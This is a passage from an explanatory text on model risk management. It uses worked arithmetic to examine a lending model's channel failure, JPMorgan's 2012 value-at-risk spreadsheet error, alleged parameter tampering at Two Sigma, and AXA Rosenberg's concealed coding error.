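But the calculation assumes independent defaults, and the Federal Reserve and OCC warned in 2011 that the right statistical test depends on assumptions like this. When a factory closes, many borrowers miss payments in the same month. If any two borrowers' defaults have a correlation of ρ, and there are N loans with a default chance of p, the standard error becomes

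√( p(1 − p) ÷ N × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] ).

Even a very small ρ has a large effect, because 100,000 loans form about five billion pairs and each pair adds a little to the total.

| Correlation between two borrowers' defaults | Standard error (percentage points) | The 0.6-point gap, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.044 | 13.5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.147 | 4.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.445 | 1.3 |
| 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.6 |

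With a correlation of 0.001 between loans, the year's result is 1.3 standard errors from the forecast, which is unremarkable. The 100,000 loans carry about as much information as 990 independent ones. Making more loans in the same year would add little information, because the new borrowers would live through the same economy.

The validator can estimate the correlation ρ from the bank's past default rates. When a bank makes many loans, nearly all the variation in its yearly default rate comes from causes that borrowers share, so ρ is roughly the variance of that rate divided by p(1 − p). If the rate has typically been 0.45 percentage points above or below 2.0%, ρ is about 0.001. She treats this estimate as a rough guide because ten years of records contain only ten yearly rates and perhaps one recession.

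The figure of 13.5 still rules out the possibility that the bank happened to pick 600 unlucky people with unconnected troubles. Something affected many loans together, and it could be the economy or a fault in the model. The bank might get through a bad year by holding higher reserves, but it has to repair a faulty model.

To the causes given in the 2011 guidance, the OCC had added changes in the economy or in business practices, and problems with the data. The validator begins with the data, the cheapest to check. The definition of default has not changed and the feeds are clean. Then she splits the loans by region, month, size and the way the customer applied. Only the last split is revealing:

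| Where the customer applied | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch or the bank's own website | 80,000 | 1,440 (1.8%) | 1,520 (1.9%) |
| Price-comparison website | 20,000 | 560 (2.8%) | 1,080 (5.4%) |

Soon after the model's release, the marketing department had signed a contract with a price-comparison website. The development data included no customers from such websites, and the model's statement of purpose did not cover them. Nobody told the validators. The model's owner should have, but he saw the website as a new source of customers and did not think of it as a change to the model.

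The comparison is much stronger evidence than the overall gap, because a bad economy that year would have raised defaults in both groups, and the branch customers defaulted almost exactly as predicted. She cannot be certain, since a downturn might hurt online borrowers more than branch customers, but a fault in how the model treats online borrowers is now the best explanation.

The change log would not have shown this, because nobody had changed the code. The OCC told examiners to consider how managers assess the effect of new products and services on existing models, and the invented bank had no procedure for doing so. The bank now requires its marketing department to notify the risk function before opening a new channel.

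### The change request

While the quant works on a repair, the bank must decide how to handle new applicants. The validator proposes an overlay, a judgemental adjustment to a model's output. The bank will double the estimated chance of default for comparison-website customers, since 5.4% is about twice 2.8%. The OCC accepted overlays if the bank documented and back-tested them and showed results with and without them. Banks could also temporarily use a benchmark model when the main one was failing, but that would not help here because the validator fitted her benchmark to the same old loans.

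Recalibrating would be the quickest permanent repair. Adding about 0.27 to every applicant's score would raise the average prediction from 2.0% to 2.6%, which would make the predicted total for last year correct. But the estimate would be about 2.3% for branch customers, of whom 1.9% default, and only 3.6% for comparison-website customers, of whom 5.4% default. The bank would overcharge branch customers and undercharge comparison-website customers, and a report that showed only the average would not reveal either error.

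The quant instead proposes two new inputs: whether the bank has verified the applicant's income, and how many lenders the applicant has approached in the past month. The change request describes the change, the reason for it, its expected effect and the planned tests. The invented bank treats any new input as a material change, so version 2.0 needs a full validation, whereas a recalibration would have needed only an independent review. Version 2.0 also gets its own inventory entry with a cross-reference to the old one, as the Federal Reserve and OCC advised for any variation that needs separate validation.

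The quant fits version 2.0 to the old loans and the first 75,000 of the new ones, and keeps back the latest 25,000 for a comparison:

| Loans kept back | Actual defaults | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch or own website (20,000) | 380 | 360 | 370 |
| Comparison website (5,000) | 270 | 140 | 250 |

Version 2.0 is clearly better, though still a little low. The validator repeats the comparison with her own code and notes that these loans come from the same year as the fitting data, so they don't show how the new version would perform in a different economy.

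For the next three months the bank runs both versions on every live application. It makes decisions using version 1.0 with the overlay and only records the results from version 2.0. This parallel run can show whether the new program works on live data and which customers the change would affect. It can't yet show which version forecasts better, because hardly any of these loans will default within three months. Of 40,000 applications, both versions approve 23,000 and refuse 14,000. Version 2.0 would refuse 2,000 that the bank approves and approve 1,000 that the bank refuses.

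In a year the bank will know which of the 2,000 borrowers defaulted, but it will never know which of the 1,000 would have, because it didn't lend to them. Every lending model lacks this data, and a parallel run doesn't supply it. The validator suggests lending to 200 of the 1,000, chosen at random. If 5% of them default, the experiment will cost about $60,000, which the owner agrees to pay.

At the end of the quarter the validator signs off on version 2.0. She carries over the old finding about years of low unemployment, which the new version does not fix. The owner accepts the remaining limits in writing. The release team then installs version 2.0, removes the overlay the same day, and keeps version 1.0 ready in case the bank has to return to it. If the overlay stayed in place, it would double the estimates of a model that already allows for these customers, and the bank would turn many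 of them away for no reason.

### What examiners asked to see

An examiner who visited this bank would have reviewed its records rather than redone the validation. The OCC told its examiners to start with policies, committee minutes, audit reports and lists of open issues, and to ask managers what had changed since the last visit, including new delivery channels and changes in data, staff, models and markets. The examiner then chose samples of model documents and validation reports to read.

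The questionnaire at the back of the handbook had yes-or-no questions, each with a space for the supporting document. One was whether staff had enough cross-training that no part of the work depended on a single employee. A "no" was a reason to look further but didn't by itself count against the bank. Examiners also checked whether somebody had verified that the bank had fixed the defects on its lists.

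At the invented bank, the file on version 2.0 would satisfy most of these questions. The comparison-website contract is more worrying, because the bank's paperwork was in order in the year the contract did the damage. An examiner would have found the problem only by asking about new channels and then asking whether the data used to build the lending model included customers like those who came through them.

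### How many people the work takes

Some banks have several hundred models. Deloitte's *EMEA Model Risk Management Survey*, which covered 80 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa between November 2020 and February 2021, found an average of about 90 models in the inventories of small banks, 170 for medium banks and 650 for large ones. In a later survey of the same broad region, Deloitte (2025) put the averages at 58, 132 and 365. The two surveys may have drawn on different banks and divided them by size differently, so large banks did not necessarily scrap nearly half their models. Deloitte also described the numbers as stable since 2023. The counts depend on how complete the inventories are, and in 2025 a quarter of the banks had less than 75% of their models in a formal inventory.

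In the 2022 RMA survey, the median institution had two full-time model developers for every validator. RMA had not reported the number of developers before, so it had no earlier ratio for comparison. The ratio also combines banks of very different sizes and doesn't account for how difficult the models are.

A rough calculation shows why a validation team has to ration its time. Suppose a bank has 365 models, Deloitte's average for a large bank, and 30 validators who each work 48 weeks a year. If the team fully validated every model every year, each validator would have about 12 models and four weeks for each. If it instead validated 60 top-tier models every year, 120 middle-tier models every two years, and 185 bottom-tier models every four years, it would have about 166 full validations a year and nearly nine weeks of one person's time for each. New models and material changes would add to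 that work, so the invented bank's lending model would compete for validators' time with routine work on models that matter much less.

Risk.net, a trade publication, reported in *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say* that banks were spending scarce resources on validating models of limited importance, and feared that their teams might not keep up with internal and regulatory demands. A bank under that pressure can move models to lower tiers, validate them less often or shorten each validation. The risk function usually knows which models need less time, but when it is wrong, the mistake can go unnoticed until the next validation.

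## JPMorgan's 2012 trading-loss model, approved by its validators and wrong

In late January 2012, validators at JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, approved a new value-at-risk model for the bank's chief investment office, and the office's reported risk fell by half. One of the model's spreadsheets contained a wrong formula. By the end of the year, the office had lost at least $6.2 billion on the trades the new model mainly affected. The validators worked in a separate team and could have rejected the model, and the Federal Reserve and OCC's guidance on model risk had been in force for almost ten months when they approved it.

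Most of what outsiders know about the case comes from two investigations. A task force of JPMorgan managers published its report in January 2013, and staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a 300-page bipartisan report in March. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, called the bank's report an inside job and pointed out that its view of the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, matched what Dimon had already concluded about himself. That is a good reason to be wary of what the managers wrote about their superiors. Their account of the model is easier to trust because it embarrasses the bank and because the Senate staff, who had the bank's emails, described much the same faults. The two groups disagreed mostly about motive.

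### A portfolio that grew while the bank tried to shrink it

The chief investment office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Most of the money was in ordinary bonds, but a few traders in London also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, which the bank called the synthetic credit portfolio. These contracts work like insurance against companies defaulting on their debts. One side pays a regular premium, and the other pays out if a default occurs. One trader, Bruno Iksil, took positions so large that they moved the market, and rivals called him the London Whale.

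The portfolio began mainly as protection against a wave of defaults. In late 2011 the bank wanted the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the sum of its assets after each is multiplied by a regulatory weight for its riskiness. The higher this total, the more capital a bank must hold. The obvious way to reduce it was to close positions, but that would have meant taking losses at once. The traders instead added positions that were supposed to offset the existing ones, in part by selling insurance on financially strong companies. According to the Senate staff, the net amount covered by the contracts grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later.

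### How value-at-risk works and how a bank tests it

A value-at-risk model estimates the range of gains and losses that a bank's current positions could produce the next day, usually from recent market movements. JPMorgan set the figure it used for this limit at the 95% level, so losses should exceed it on about one trading day in twenty. If daily results follow a bell curve, the 95% figure is 1.645 times their standard deviation, so an error that halves the measured standard deviation also halves the value-at-risk. For example, a standard deviation of $80 million gives a value-at-risk of about $132 million, while one of $40 million gives about $66 million.

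To back-test the model, a tester counts exceptions, the banks' term for days when the loss was larger than the model estimated. The calculation below again assumes a bell curve and shows how many exceptions to expect in 250 trading days, roughly a year.

| Level | Exceptions if the model is right | Exceptions if it reports half the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.5 | 31 |
| 95% | 12.5 | 51 |

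Bank capital rules apply this test at the 99% level. A correct model has about an 11% chance of producing five or more exceptions in a year, so five are only weak evidence that a model is wrong. Its chance of producing ten or more is about 1 in 4,000, and at that point supervisors presume that the model is wrong. Exceptions can also raise the capital a bank must hold against trading losses, which depends on its value-at-risk multiplied by a factor that starts at 3 and rises to 4 as exceptions accumulate. In a later year, an exception raised JPMorgan's factor to 3.85, as the trade press reported in *JP Morgan's VAR multiplier increases following Q2 breach*.

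The higher factor is a weak deterrent by itself. A bank that reports half its true value-at-risk and is assigned the maximum factor still holds only two-thirds of the capital that its true figure would require (½ × 4 ÷ 3). Most of the pressure on the bank has to come from supervisors who insist that it repair the model.

An error that halves the reported risk should show up quickly. At the 95% level, a model reporting half the true figure would produce about four exceptions in its first 20 trading days, where a correct model would produce one. A correct model would produce four or more in 20 days less than 2% of the time. But the test needs an accurate record of daily losses, and in 2012 the office's traders supplied the prices the bank used to calculate those losses.

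### From a breached limit to a new model

JPMorgan limited value-at-risk to $125 million for the whole bank and $95 million for the chief investment office. In mid-January 2012, the office's growing portfolio pushed the bank above its overall limit four days in a row. The bank's risk managers asked for a temporary increase to $140 million until 31 January and told senior executives that a better model for the office was nearly ready. Dimon approved the increase by email. The office's own limit also rose to $105 million.

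Work on the new model had begun in 2011. The traders believed that the old one exaggerated the portfolio's risk, and new capital rules gave the bank another reason to replace it. The trader who supervised the portfolio asked a mathematician in the office who reported to him to build the replacement. The task force found that the mathematician had never developed a value-at-risk model and did not get the help he asked for. The office had considered but rejected the model that JPMorgan's investment bank already used for similar products.

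The Model Review Group, the bank's validation team, received the new model in November 2011. In January, as the breach continued, people in the office wanted a decision. The task force quoted an email urging colleagues to keep the pressure on "our friends" in model validation. It found some evidence that the reviewers sped up their work in response, and thought this might have made them more willing to overlook flaws in how the model operated.

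The Model Review Group approved the model on 30 January, one day before the temporary limit expired. The office had already applied it to the figures for 27 January, which cut the office's value-at-risk from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the limit breach without the traders selling anything. They kept buying while the new model was in use, and JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) dated most of the build-up to before 23 March.

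The model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and somebody had to copy and paste figures from one to the next by hand each day. In April a reviewer noticed that the calculation used a different method of estimating default rates from the one the Model Review Group had approved. This made little difference to the result, but it led people to look harder, and they soon found a more serious mistake. On 10 May the bank went back to the old model. It also restated the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter, from $67 million to $129 million.

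### Dividing by the wrong number

The model measured daily changes in certain rates, including default rates implied by market prices. To make changes in high and low rates comparable, the mathematician meant to divide each change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided by their sum.

Suppose a rate rises from 2% to 3%. The change is one percentage point and the average of the two rates is 2.5%, so the relative change should be 40%. The spreadsheet would divide by their sum, 5%, and report 20%.

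| Old rate | New rate | Change ÷ average (intended) | Change ÷ sum (actual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 3.0% | 40.0% | 20.0% |
| 2.0% | 2.2% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| 5.0% | 4.0% | −22.2% | −11.1% |

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so dividing by the sum instead of the average halved every change. The error was hard to spot in the output because there would have been no wild values, large moves would still have looked larger than small ones, and rises and falls would have had the right signs. But anyone who entered 2% and 3% and worked out the answer separately would have found it in a minute. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) treated the episode as an extreme case of the familiar problem of spreadsheet errors, which colleagues can add to as a file circulates.

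The formula error may not explain the whole drop from $132 million to $66 million, even though the error and the drop are both a factor of two. The task force said the error had probably halved measured volatility where it occurred, but it could not tell whether the error affected every instrument or how much it lowered the total. The new model also used a different method, which its developers had expected to produce a lower figure.

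A second weakness in the spreadsheets also made the positions look less risky. Some of the contracts traded rarely, so the bank entered the same price for several days in a row, and the model treated an unchanged price as a sign of a calm market. If a price fell by 10% over five days in equal steps while the spreadsheet kept the old price, the model would register no movement on any of those days. The office tried to correct for this by using price changes in more frequently traded contracts, but the task force found that it did so inconsistently.

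The task force also could not establish when the division error got into the spreadsheets. If it was there in January, validators who rebuilt the calculation would have caught it. If somebody introduced it later, no review in January could have found it, and the failure was in change control. The log of code changes that the 2011 guidance called for would have shown when the error was introduced.

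### What the validators saw and skipped

The guidance's three conditions for effective challenge were incentives, competence and influence, and JPMorgan's approval went wrong on more than one of them.

The incentives around the model were poor from the start. The person who wanted a lower figure commissioned it, and its author worked for him. Banks cannot always avoid this, because the people who use a model often have the best reason to notice that it is wrong. The reviewers did not work for the traders, so they formally had the independence that the guidance recommended. But the traders had a limit due to expire on a fixed date, and the reviewers, despite their independence, worked to the same deadline.

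Lack of technical skill seems a less likely explanation. The reviewers noticed the manual copying and recorded that it was prone to error. They also asked for back-testing, but when the office lacked the data for an extensive test, they showed poor judgement in accepting a limited one. In the task force's view, they also did not analyse its results well enough. The guidance called for documentation and compensating controls when data was missing. The numbers above suggest that a full test on a year of reliable data would have produced dozens of exceptions if the model really was reporting half the true figure.

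The bank could have run a simpler check without a year of data. On the day of the change, it had two figures for the same positions, one twice the other. A validator could have refused to approve the model until someone had worked out how much of the $66 million difference came from the new method and how much from different data. Any unexplained remainder would have been a reason to look for a mistake. Neither investigation described anyone doing this before the approval, and a team working to a deadline is unlikely to do it unless required.

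The most important part of the Model Review Group's approval was its condition that the office replace the manual spreadsheets with an automated calculation. According to the task force, the reviewers had no good reason to think the office could do this on the agreed timetable, and neither they nor the office's own risk managers checked whether it had. The magazine CFO reported that the office never automated the calculation. The model stayed in use because the approval did not require the office to stop using it.

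The guidance called for tight constraints on a model with serious defects, but JPMorgan approved a process that its reviewers had called error-prone and let the traders take full advantage of its lower risk figure. A cautious bank could have run the old model alongside the new one and applied the limit to the higher of the two figures until the automation was finished. The office would then have had to cut its positions or ask openly for a larger limit.

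The Model Review Group could have withheld approval. The office's own risk managers could have objected to the model, but the task force found that they were not independent enough of the business they monitored. The executives who granted the temporary limit could have asked why the figure was about to fall. The OCC might have intervened too. According to the Senate staff, the bank had told the agency about both the breach and the change of model, but examiners pursued neither at the time.

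Forensic Legibility's *Case 088*, an unsigned account of the affair, traces the basic fault to the rules for proposing models. It argues that JPMorgan's reviewers asked whether the new method was defensible but gave too little weight to the fact that the office subject to the limit had proposed it. The argument is good, but banning such proposals would go too far, since a trading desk may be right that the existing model overstates its risk. A narrower rule would solve most of the problem by requiring whoever set the limit to decide again how much risk it should allow whenever a new model changes the measurement. Otherwise, if a model halves the figure for every portfolio and the limit stays at $95 million, the desk can hold twice as much as before.

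The investigators disagreed about why the office wanted the change. The task force accepted that the traders, the mathematician and the office's risk managers believed the old model was too conservative. The Senate staff thought the bank had let the office raise limits, change its risk models and keep trading despite the warnings. Both can be true, because people who sincerely think a measure is unfair will also welcome the relief when it changes. Neither investigation showed that anyone put the division error into the spreadsheet on purpose, which separates this case from the deliberate concealment in the next section.

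### How much of the loss the model caused

A wrong value-at-risk figure can cause losses indirectly, by allowing positions that a correct figure would have prevented. Under the old model, the office's value-at-risk averaged $129 million in the first quarter, well over even the temporary limit of $105 million. Strictly applying the limit to that figure would have prevented much of the portfolio's growth and made the losses much smaller.

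But the bank was not applying its limits strictly. The Senate staff counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels between January and April 2012, and the bank usually responded by raising the limit or letting the breach stand. Executives who had raised the limit once in January might have raised it again in February. With a correct model, they would have had to raise it knowingly and several times. That would have been an improvement, but nobody can say whether it would have stopped the trading.

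A correct figure also would not have shown the bank how large the loss could be. If $129 million is the one-day figure, the usual scaling multiplies it by the square root of the number of trading days, which gives about $2 billion for a full year. The actual loss was three times that. The scaling assumes that a bank can trade at market prices, but JPMorgan's traders held so much of certain contracts that they could not sell without moving prices against themselves.

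Another of the bank's models came much closer. Early in 2012, a new capital measure of rare losses over a full year estimated that the portfolio could lose about $6.3 billion. The office's staff rejected this result as unbelievable but accepted the lower value-at-risk figure. This suggests that they judged models by their answers, which the Federal Reserve and OCC had warned about in 2011. One accurate estimate does not prove that the new measure was sound, but the bank should have investigated such a large disagreement between the two models before adding to the portfolio.

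Contemporary accounts differed on how much they blamed the model. The news report reproduced in Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* said the formula that understated risk had fuelled the loss. The trade press, in *JP Morgan report confirms RWA reduction led to CIO loss*, followed the task force in blaming management failures and the misguided plan to cut risk-weighted assets while staying profitable. The second explanation fits the order of events better. The traders had chosen the strategy, and their portfolio had breached the limit, before the bank adopted the new model. Adopting it removed the limit's constraint on the traders just as that constraint had begun to take effect.

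The traders' valuations, or marks, were a separate problem. These contracts did not trade on an exchange, so at the end of each day the traders chose a price from the range that dealers were quoting. Normal practice was to use a price near the middle. Suppose dealers would buy a contract at 98 and sell it at 102. A trader who owns $10 billion of it and records 102 instead of 100 raises the portfolio's reported value by $200 million without any money changing hands.

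The Senate staff found that in the first quarter the traders had begun to record prices that differed from the midpoints between buyers' and sellers' quotes, and that by mid-March a spreadsheet kept inside the office showed a $432 million gap between the two. In July the bank cut its first-quarter net income by $459 million. The SEC, the US securities regulator, concluded in 2013 that the bank had misstated those results, that its testing of the traders' prices was weak and that managers had failed to keep the board's audit committee informed. US prosecutors charged two of the traders with hiding losses but dropped the charges in 2017.

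The marks hid the underlying losses during the weeks when the traders were adding most to the portfolio. They also could have weakened any back-test of the new model. If the true loss on a day is $90 million and the traders' prices show $50 million, a value-at-risk of $66 million passes a test it should fail. The validators therefore needed prices from someone other than the traders before they could rely on the results.

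### What the regulators and the bank changed

On 14 January 2013 JPMorgan agreed to consent orders with the Federal Reserve and the OCC, which bound it to correct its faults. The Federal Reserve's order covered risk controls, the modelling of losses and internal audit. In September 2013 four US and British regulators announced fines totalling about $920 million, and the US derivatives regulator added $100 million the next month. The fines were for weak controls, misstated accounts and the conduct of the trading, so they do not measure what the model error cost.

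JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing for investors, also listed changes for the board. The directors' risk committee was to receive more systematic reports on model approvals, significant model risk and responses to breached limits, so a model that ended a breach could appear in reports on both approvals and breaches. The committee would also have to agree before the chief risk officer was hired or fired, which gives that person some protection when refusing a request from the business. The board halved Dimon's pay for the year to $11.5 million, holding him responsible as chief executive.

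Michael Cavanagh, the executive who led the task force, blamed "sloppy implementation". IBTimes UK's *JP Morgan Earnings* quoted him as saying that the bank had strengthened the Model Review Group and its approval process, and had reviewed all its value-at-risk models for market risk. That review was sensible, since other offices probably filled in spreadsheets by hand too.

The Federal Reserve's inspector general also reviewed how the Federal Reserve had supervised the chief investment office and recommended improvements. beSpacific's *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes* reproduced the summary of that review.

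JPMorgan moved the portfolio to its investment bank, and in the spring of 2013 it announced at least its fourth value-at-risk model for these positions since January 2012. According to Better Markets' copy of the news report, the bank's reason was consistency with similar products elsewhere in the investment bank. The bank said the effect on its reported average was insignificant.

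## Altered and concealed models at two investment firms

JPMorgan's validators missed what seems to have been an honest mistake. Validators have a harder job when a quant alters a model after they approve it, or when a senior person learns of an error and tells staff to keep quiet. US authorities accuse a quant at Two Sigma, an investment manager in New York, of secretly altering approved models. At AXA Rosenberg, an investment manager in California, the founder told staff to keep quiet about an error.

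Neither firm is a bank, so the 2011 guidance did not apply to them. The SEC regulated both, and it requires investment advisers to adopt and implement written policies reasonably designed to prevent breaches of the law. That requirement is binding, unlike the bank guidance.

### Numbers outside the program at Two Sigma

Two Sigma trades on price forecasts from many models. A forecasting model consists of a program and parameters, the numbers the program reads when it runs. Firms often keep parameters in a database, separate from the program, so staff can refit a model to new data without releasing new software. In a January 2025 case against Two Sigma, the SEC said the firm's staff had long known that many people could edit the database that held the parameters.

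The SEC alleged in *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) that the quant, Jian Wu, secretly manipulated at least fourteen models between November 2021 and August 2023. He had created or helped create all of them. He told the firm that they produced unique forecasts, but according to the SEC his changes made them largely copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models.

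A simplified, invented formula shows how one parameter could do this. Suppose a new model starts from a raw signal that partly repeats what the firm's existing models already forecast. The program removes the repetition by subtraction:

new forecast = raw signal − b × existing forecast

Suppose also that the raw signal is 0.8 × the existing forecast + 0.6 × new information, and that the forecast and the new information are unrelated and each have a standard deviation of 1. If b is 0.8, the subtraction leaves only the new information. Any other value of b leaves some of the existing forecast in the result.

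| Value of b in the database | Correlation between the new and existing forecasts |
|---|---|
| 0.8 (approved) | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0.80 |
| −1 | 0.95 |

The program is identical in all four rows. A colleague who reviews the code sees a sensible subtraction and approves it, and the version history shows no later change because nobody has touched the code. The 2011 bank guidance had a similar gap. Its change-control rule referred only to code, so a bank that took it literally could have left parameters uncontrolled. An AI developer's configuration file holds settings of the same kind.

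Reviewing the parameters once, before release, would not have been enough either. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* that Wu made his changes after the firm had approved and released the models. He also allegedly tested the models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after release. If so, the approvers were judging false results. The lending bank's validator avoided this problem by going back to the original loan records. To avoid it, Two Sigma's approvers would have needed to choose the test data themselves.

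### What the copies cost, and who noticed

Even a good forecast can do harm if it is copied and the firm treats it as a second opinion. Suppose a fund's existing models lead it to make a bet with an expected gain of $1 million and a standard deviation of $10 million. A new model that is equally good and independent adds a second bet of the same size. The expected gain is now $2 million, and because the two bets' swings partly cancel, the standard deviation is 10 × √2, or about $14 million. If the new model is a copy, the expected gain is still $2 million but the standard deviation is $20 million. The fund's clients take about 40% more risk for the same expected gain.

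The SEC alleged that Wu's changes caused Two Sigma to trade in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that differed from its intended strategies, and that this harmed certain clients by at least $165 million. The firm repaid them. Some portfolios may have gained, since larger trades can also make money, and the $165 million does not include any such gains.

The alleged motive was pay. The U.S. Attorney's Office said the deception brought Wu about $23 million in inflated year-end compensation, part of which he spent on a Manhattan apartment. Jonathan Stempel of Reuters reported in September 2025 that, according to the SEC, Two Sigma had cancelled $8 million of Wu's performance grants for 2021 and 2022 but had not recovered $17.8 million in cash bonuses for those years. When a firm pays cash bonuses for a model before checking whether it adds value, the firm can withhold little pay if it later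 finds a problem.

Stempel also reported that the alleged scheme was discovered after employees noticed in 2023 that the forecasts of Wu's models were more correlated with those of other models than expected. This check is easy to run. If two forecasts are unrelated, the correlation measured over 20 independent observations has a standard error of about 0.23, so a correlation of 0.8 would be about 3.5 standard errors from zero. Forecasts on neighbouring days resemble each other, so a month of trading holds fewer than 20 independent observations, but a few months should have been enough to reveal a near copy. The check has to run continuously, because a firm that compares forecasts only before it approves a model will miss any change made afterwards.

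Prosecutors allege that Wu could still edit the evidence after Two Sigma began to investigate, and that he made further unauthorised changes to hide the earlier ones. The firm fired him in 2024. In September 2025 prosecutors charged him with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, and the SEC sued him on the same day. He was a fugitive when they announced the charges, which are allegations and not findings by a court.

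Wu has blamed the firm. In a filing quoted in Bloomberg's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025), he attributed its inadequate controls to a feud between the founders, John Overdeck and David Siegel. He has an obvious interest in that explanation, and an unlocked database would not excuse what prosecutors accuse him of. But the SEC had already faulted the same controls in its case against the firm. It is harder to judge whether the feud caused the weakness. Leaving the database open saved every researcher time, so a firm whose founders got along could easily have done the same.

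### Decimals read as percentages at AXA Rosenberg

AXA Rosenberg's model chose shares largely without human involvement. The SEC described its three parts in *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011). The Alpha Model judged companies by their earnings and valuation. The Risk Model estimated both the risk specific to each company and common factor risk, which many companies share because, for example, they are in the same industry or country. The Optimizer weighed expected returns against risks and recommended a portfolio.

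In April 2007 the firm's research centre introduced a new Risk Model, and two programmers wrote the code connecting it to the Optimizer. Some parts of the Risk Model supplied figures as decimals and others as percentages. The Optimizer had to convert the decimals to percentages, but because of an error in its code, it did not. A common factor risk of 5%, written as 0.05, would then have counted as 0.05%, a hundredth of its true size.

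The effect is larger than it sounds, because the Optimizer was comparing portfolios. Assume that the two kinds of risk are unrelated, so that total risk is the square root of the sum of their squares. These two portfolios are invented:

| Portfolio | Company-specific risk | Common factor risk | True total | Total with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread across industries | 3.0% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 3.0% |
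| Concentrated in one industry | 2.5% | 12.0% | 12.3% | 2.5% |

The concentrated portfolio has twice the risk of the other, but the error makes it look safer. The Optimizer would therefore tend to put too much money into favoured industries, and clients did complain that their portfolios were overexposed to some industries.

The research centre had tested the new Risk Model and run simulations before releasing it, but nobody independent had checked the two programmers' work. Simulations would not necessarily reveal such an error, because a portfolio with too much in one industry does well whenever that industry does well.

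An independent reviewer who studied only the Risk Model could reasonably have approved it, because the error was not in its estimates. The reviewer needed to run the Risk Model and the Optimizer together and see whether a change in one had the right effect on the other. For example, the reviewer could have doubled the risk estimate for airlines and checked that the Optimizer bought fewer airline shares. With the error in place, its purchases would hardly have changed. This is the sensitivity analysis that the bank agencies recommended, applied to two connected components, and it takes an afternoon if the reviewer has access to both.

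Barr Rosenberg, who had co-founded AXA Rosenberg and written the original model, led an informal "micro group" of trusted employees, none of whom had compliance duties. According to the SEC's order against him, *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011), only he and this group had full access to all of the code. Too few people could therefore read the code, whereas the problem at Two Sigma was that too many could change the model's parameters. Both firms could have let reviewers read all of a model while restricting who could change it.

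### Five months before the chief executive knew

An employee of the research centre found the error in June 2009 while comparing another new version of the Risk Model with the one from 2007. He presented his findings to Rosenberg and a few colleagues and urged them to fix the error immediately. Rosenberg told them to leave it until the new version was ready and to tell nobody. The employee asked whether the global chief investment officer should know, and Rosenberg said no.

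The error was hard to conceal because a team in London, which reported to the chief investment officer, had been testing the model since at least the start of 2009 in response to clients' complaints. Its members were discussing their results with the employee who had found the error, and by August they were close to finding it themselves. In early September some of the research centre's staff admitted to the team that the error existed.

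On 24 September the Investment Committee approved a change to how the model handled common factor risk, but some members did not know that the change corrected an error. In early October a director asked about the model's poor performance, and Rosenberg told the board he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. The chief executive learned of the error only in late November, when an employee felt compelled to tell him.

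The firm began an internal investigation in late December and finished it in mid-March 2010. It told SEC examiners about the error on 31 March, the day they arrived for a previously announced inspection, and told clients on 15 April, almost ten months after the discovery. Finextra's *Axa Rosenberg discovers coding error in risk program* reported on the letter to clients, in which the firm admitted that staff had not reported the error in a "complete and timely manner".

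AXA Rosenberg's written policy required staff to tell the chief executive, the chief investment officer or the general counsel about any control failure that cost $25,000 or could cost $100,000. The research centre made only rudimentary estimates of what the error had cost, so nobody had a figure to compare with those thresholds. The firm told clients that its Investment Committee reviewed changes to the model, but the SEC found that the committee rarely met. The firm also told clients that its internal controls covered the research centre, but some, including the internal audit programme, did not.

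Rosenberg's position made his instruction hard to disobey. He was chairman, owned or controlled 21% of the group, received distributions from its fees and was its leading expert on the model. In the bank guidance's terms, the employee who found the error had the competence to challenge the model but no influence over Rosenberg, who could get it changed.

### What the error cost and what the silence cost

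The SEC put the losses at $216.8 million, in 608 of the firm's 1,421 client portfolios. Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm, estimated the losses by calculating how much extra exposure the error caused each month, applying the returns on that exposure to the money invested, and assuming clients would have reinvested the difference. For example, if the error put an extra 5% of a $100 million portfolio into bank shares, and these trailed the rest of the portfolio by 8% that month, the loss would be $400,000.

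AXA Rosenberg paid $241.8 million in total to repay the losses and cover a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg separately paid $2.5 million and, the SEC announced, accepted a lifetime bar from the securities industry. Neither he nor the firm admitted or denied the findings. According to the SEC (2012), these were its first enforcement actions over errors in a quantitative investment model.

The SEC's total does not separate losses before the discovery from losses after it. The error affected US portfolios for about 29 months, and only the last three came after the discovery in June 2009. If the losses had built up evenly, about a tenth of them would have come during the concealment, but share prices moved sharply in those years and the true proportion could be quite different. An independent check of the code in 2007 would probably have saved clients more money than telling them about the error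 in 2009 would have. Disclosure would still have let them decide whether to leave their money with the firm. Instead, its staff wrongly told them that market volatility explained the results and that the risk controls were working.

The SEC also found that the research centre had breached the rule on written policies because its compliance programme did not sufficiently address the risks in developing, testing and changing the model. The firm had to hire a consultant with expertise in quantitative investing to review, among other things, how it documented errors and kept old versions of its code. The consultant could not take other work from the firm during the engagement or for two years afterwards, which removed one incentive to write a lenient report.

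### Controls against alteration and controls against silence

The two cases call for different controls because the people and the misconduct differed. An insider who alters a model has to use a computer system, which can block or at least record the attempt. But someone who hides an honest mistake may only have to say nothing, and software cannot detect that.

| Control | Against the changes alleged at Two Sigma | Against the error and silence at AXA Rosenberg |
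|---|---|---|
| Restricted write access | Blocks changes after release | No help, since the programmers had permission to write the code |
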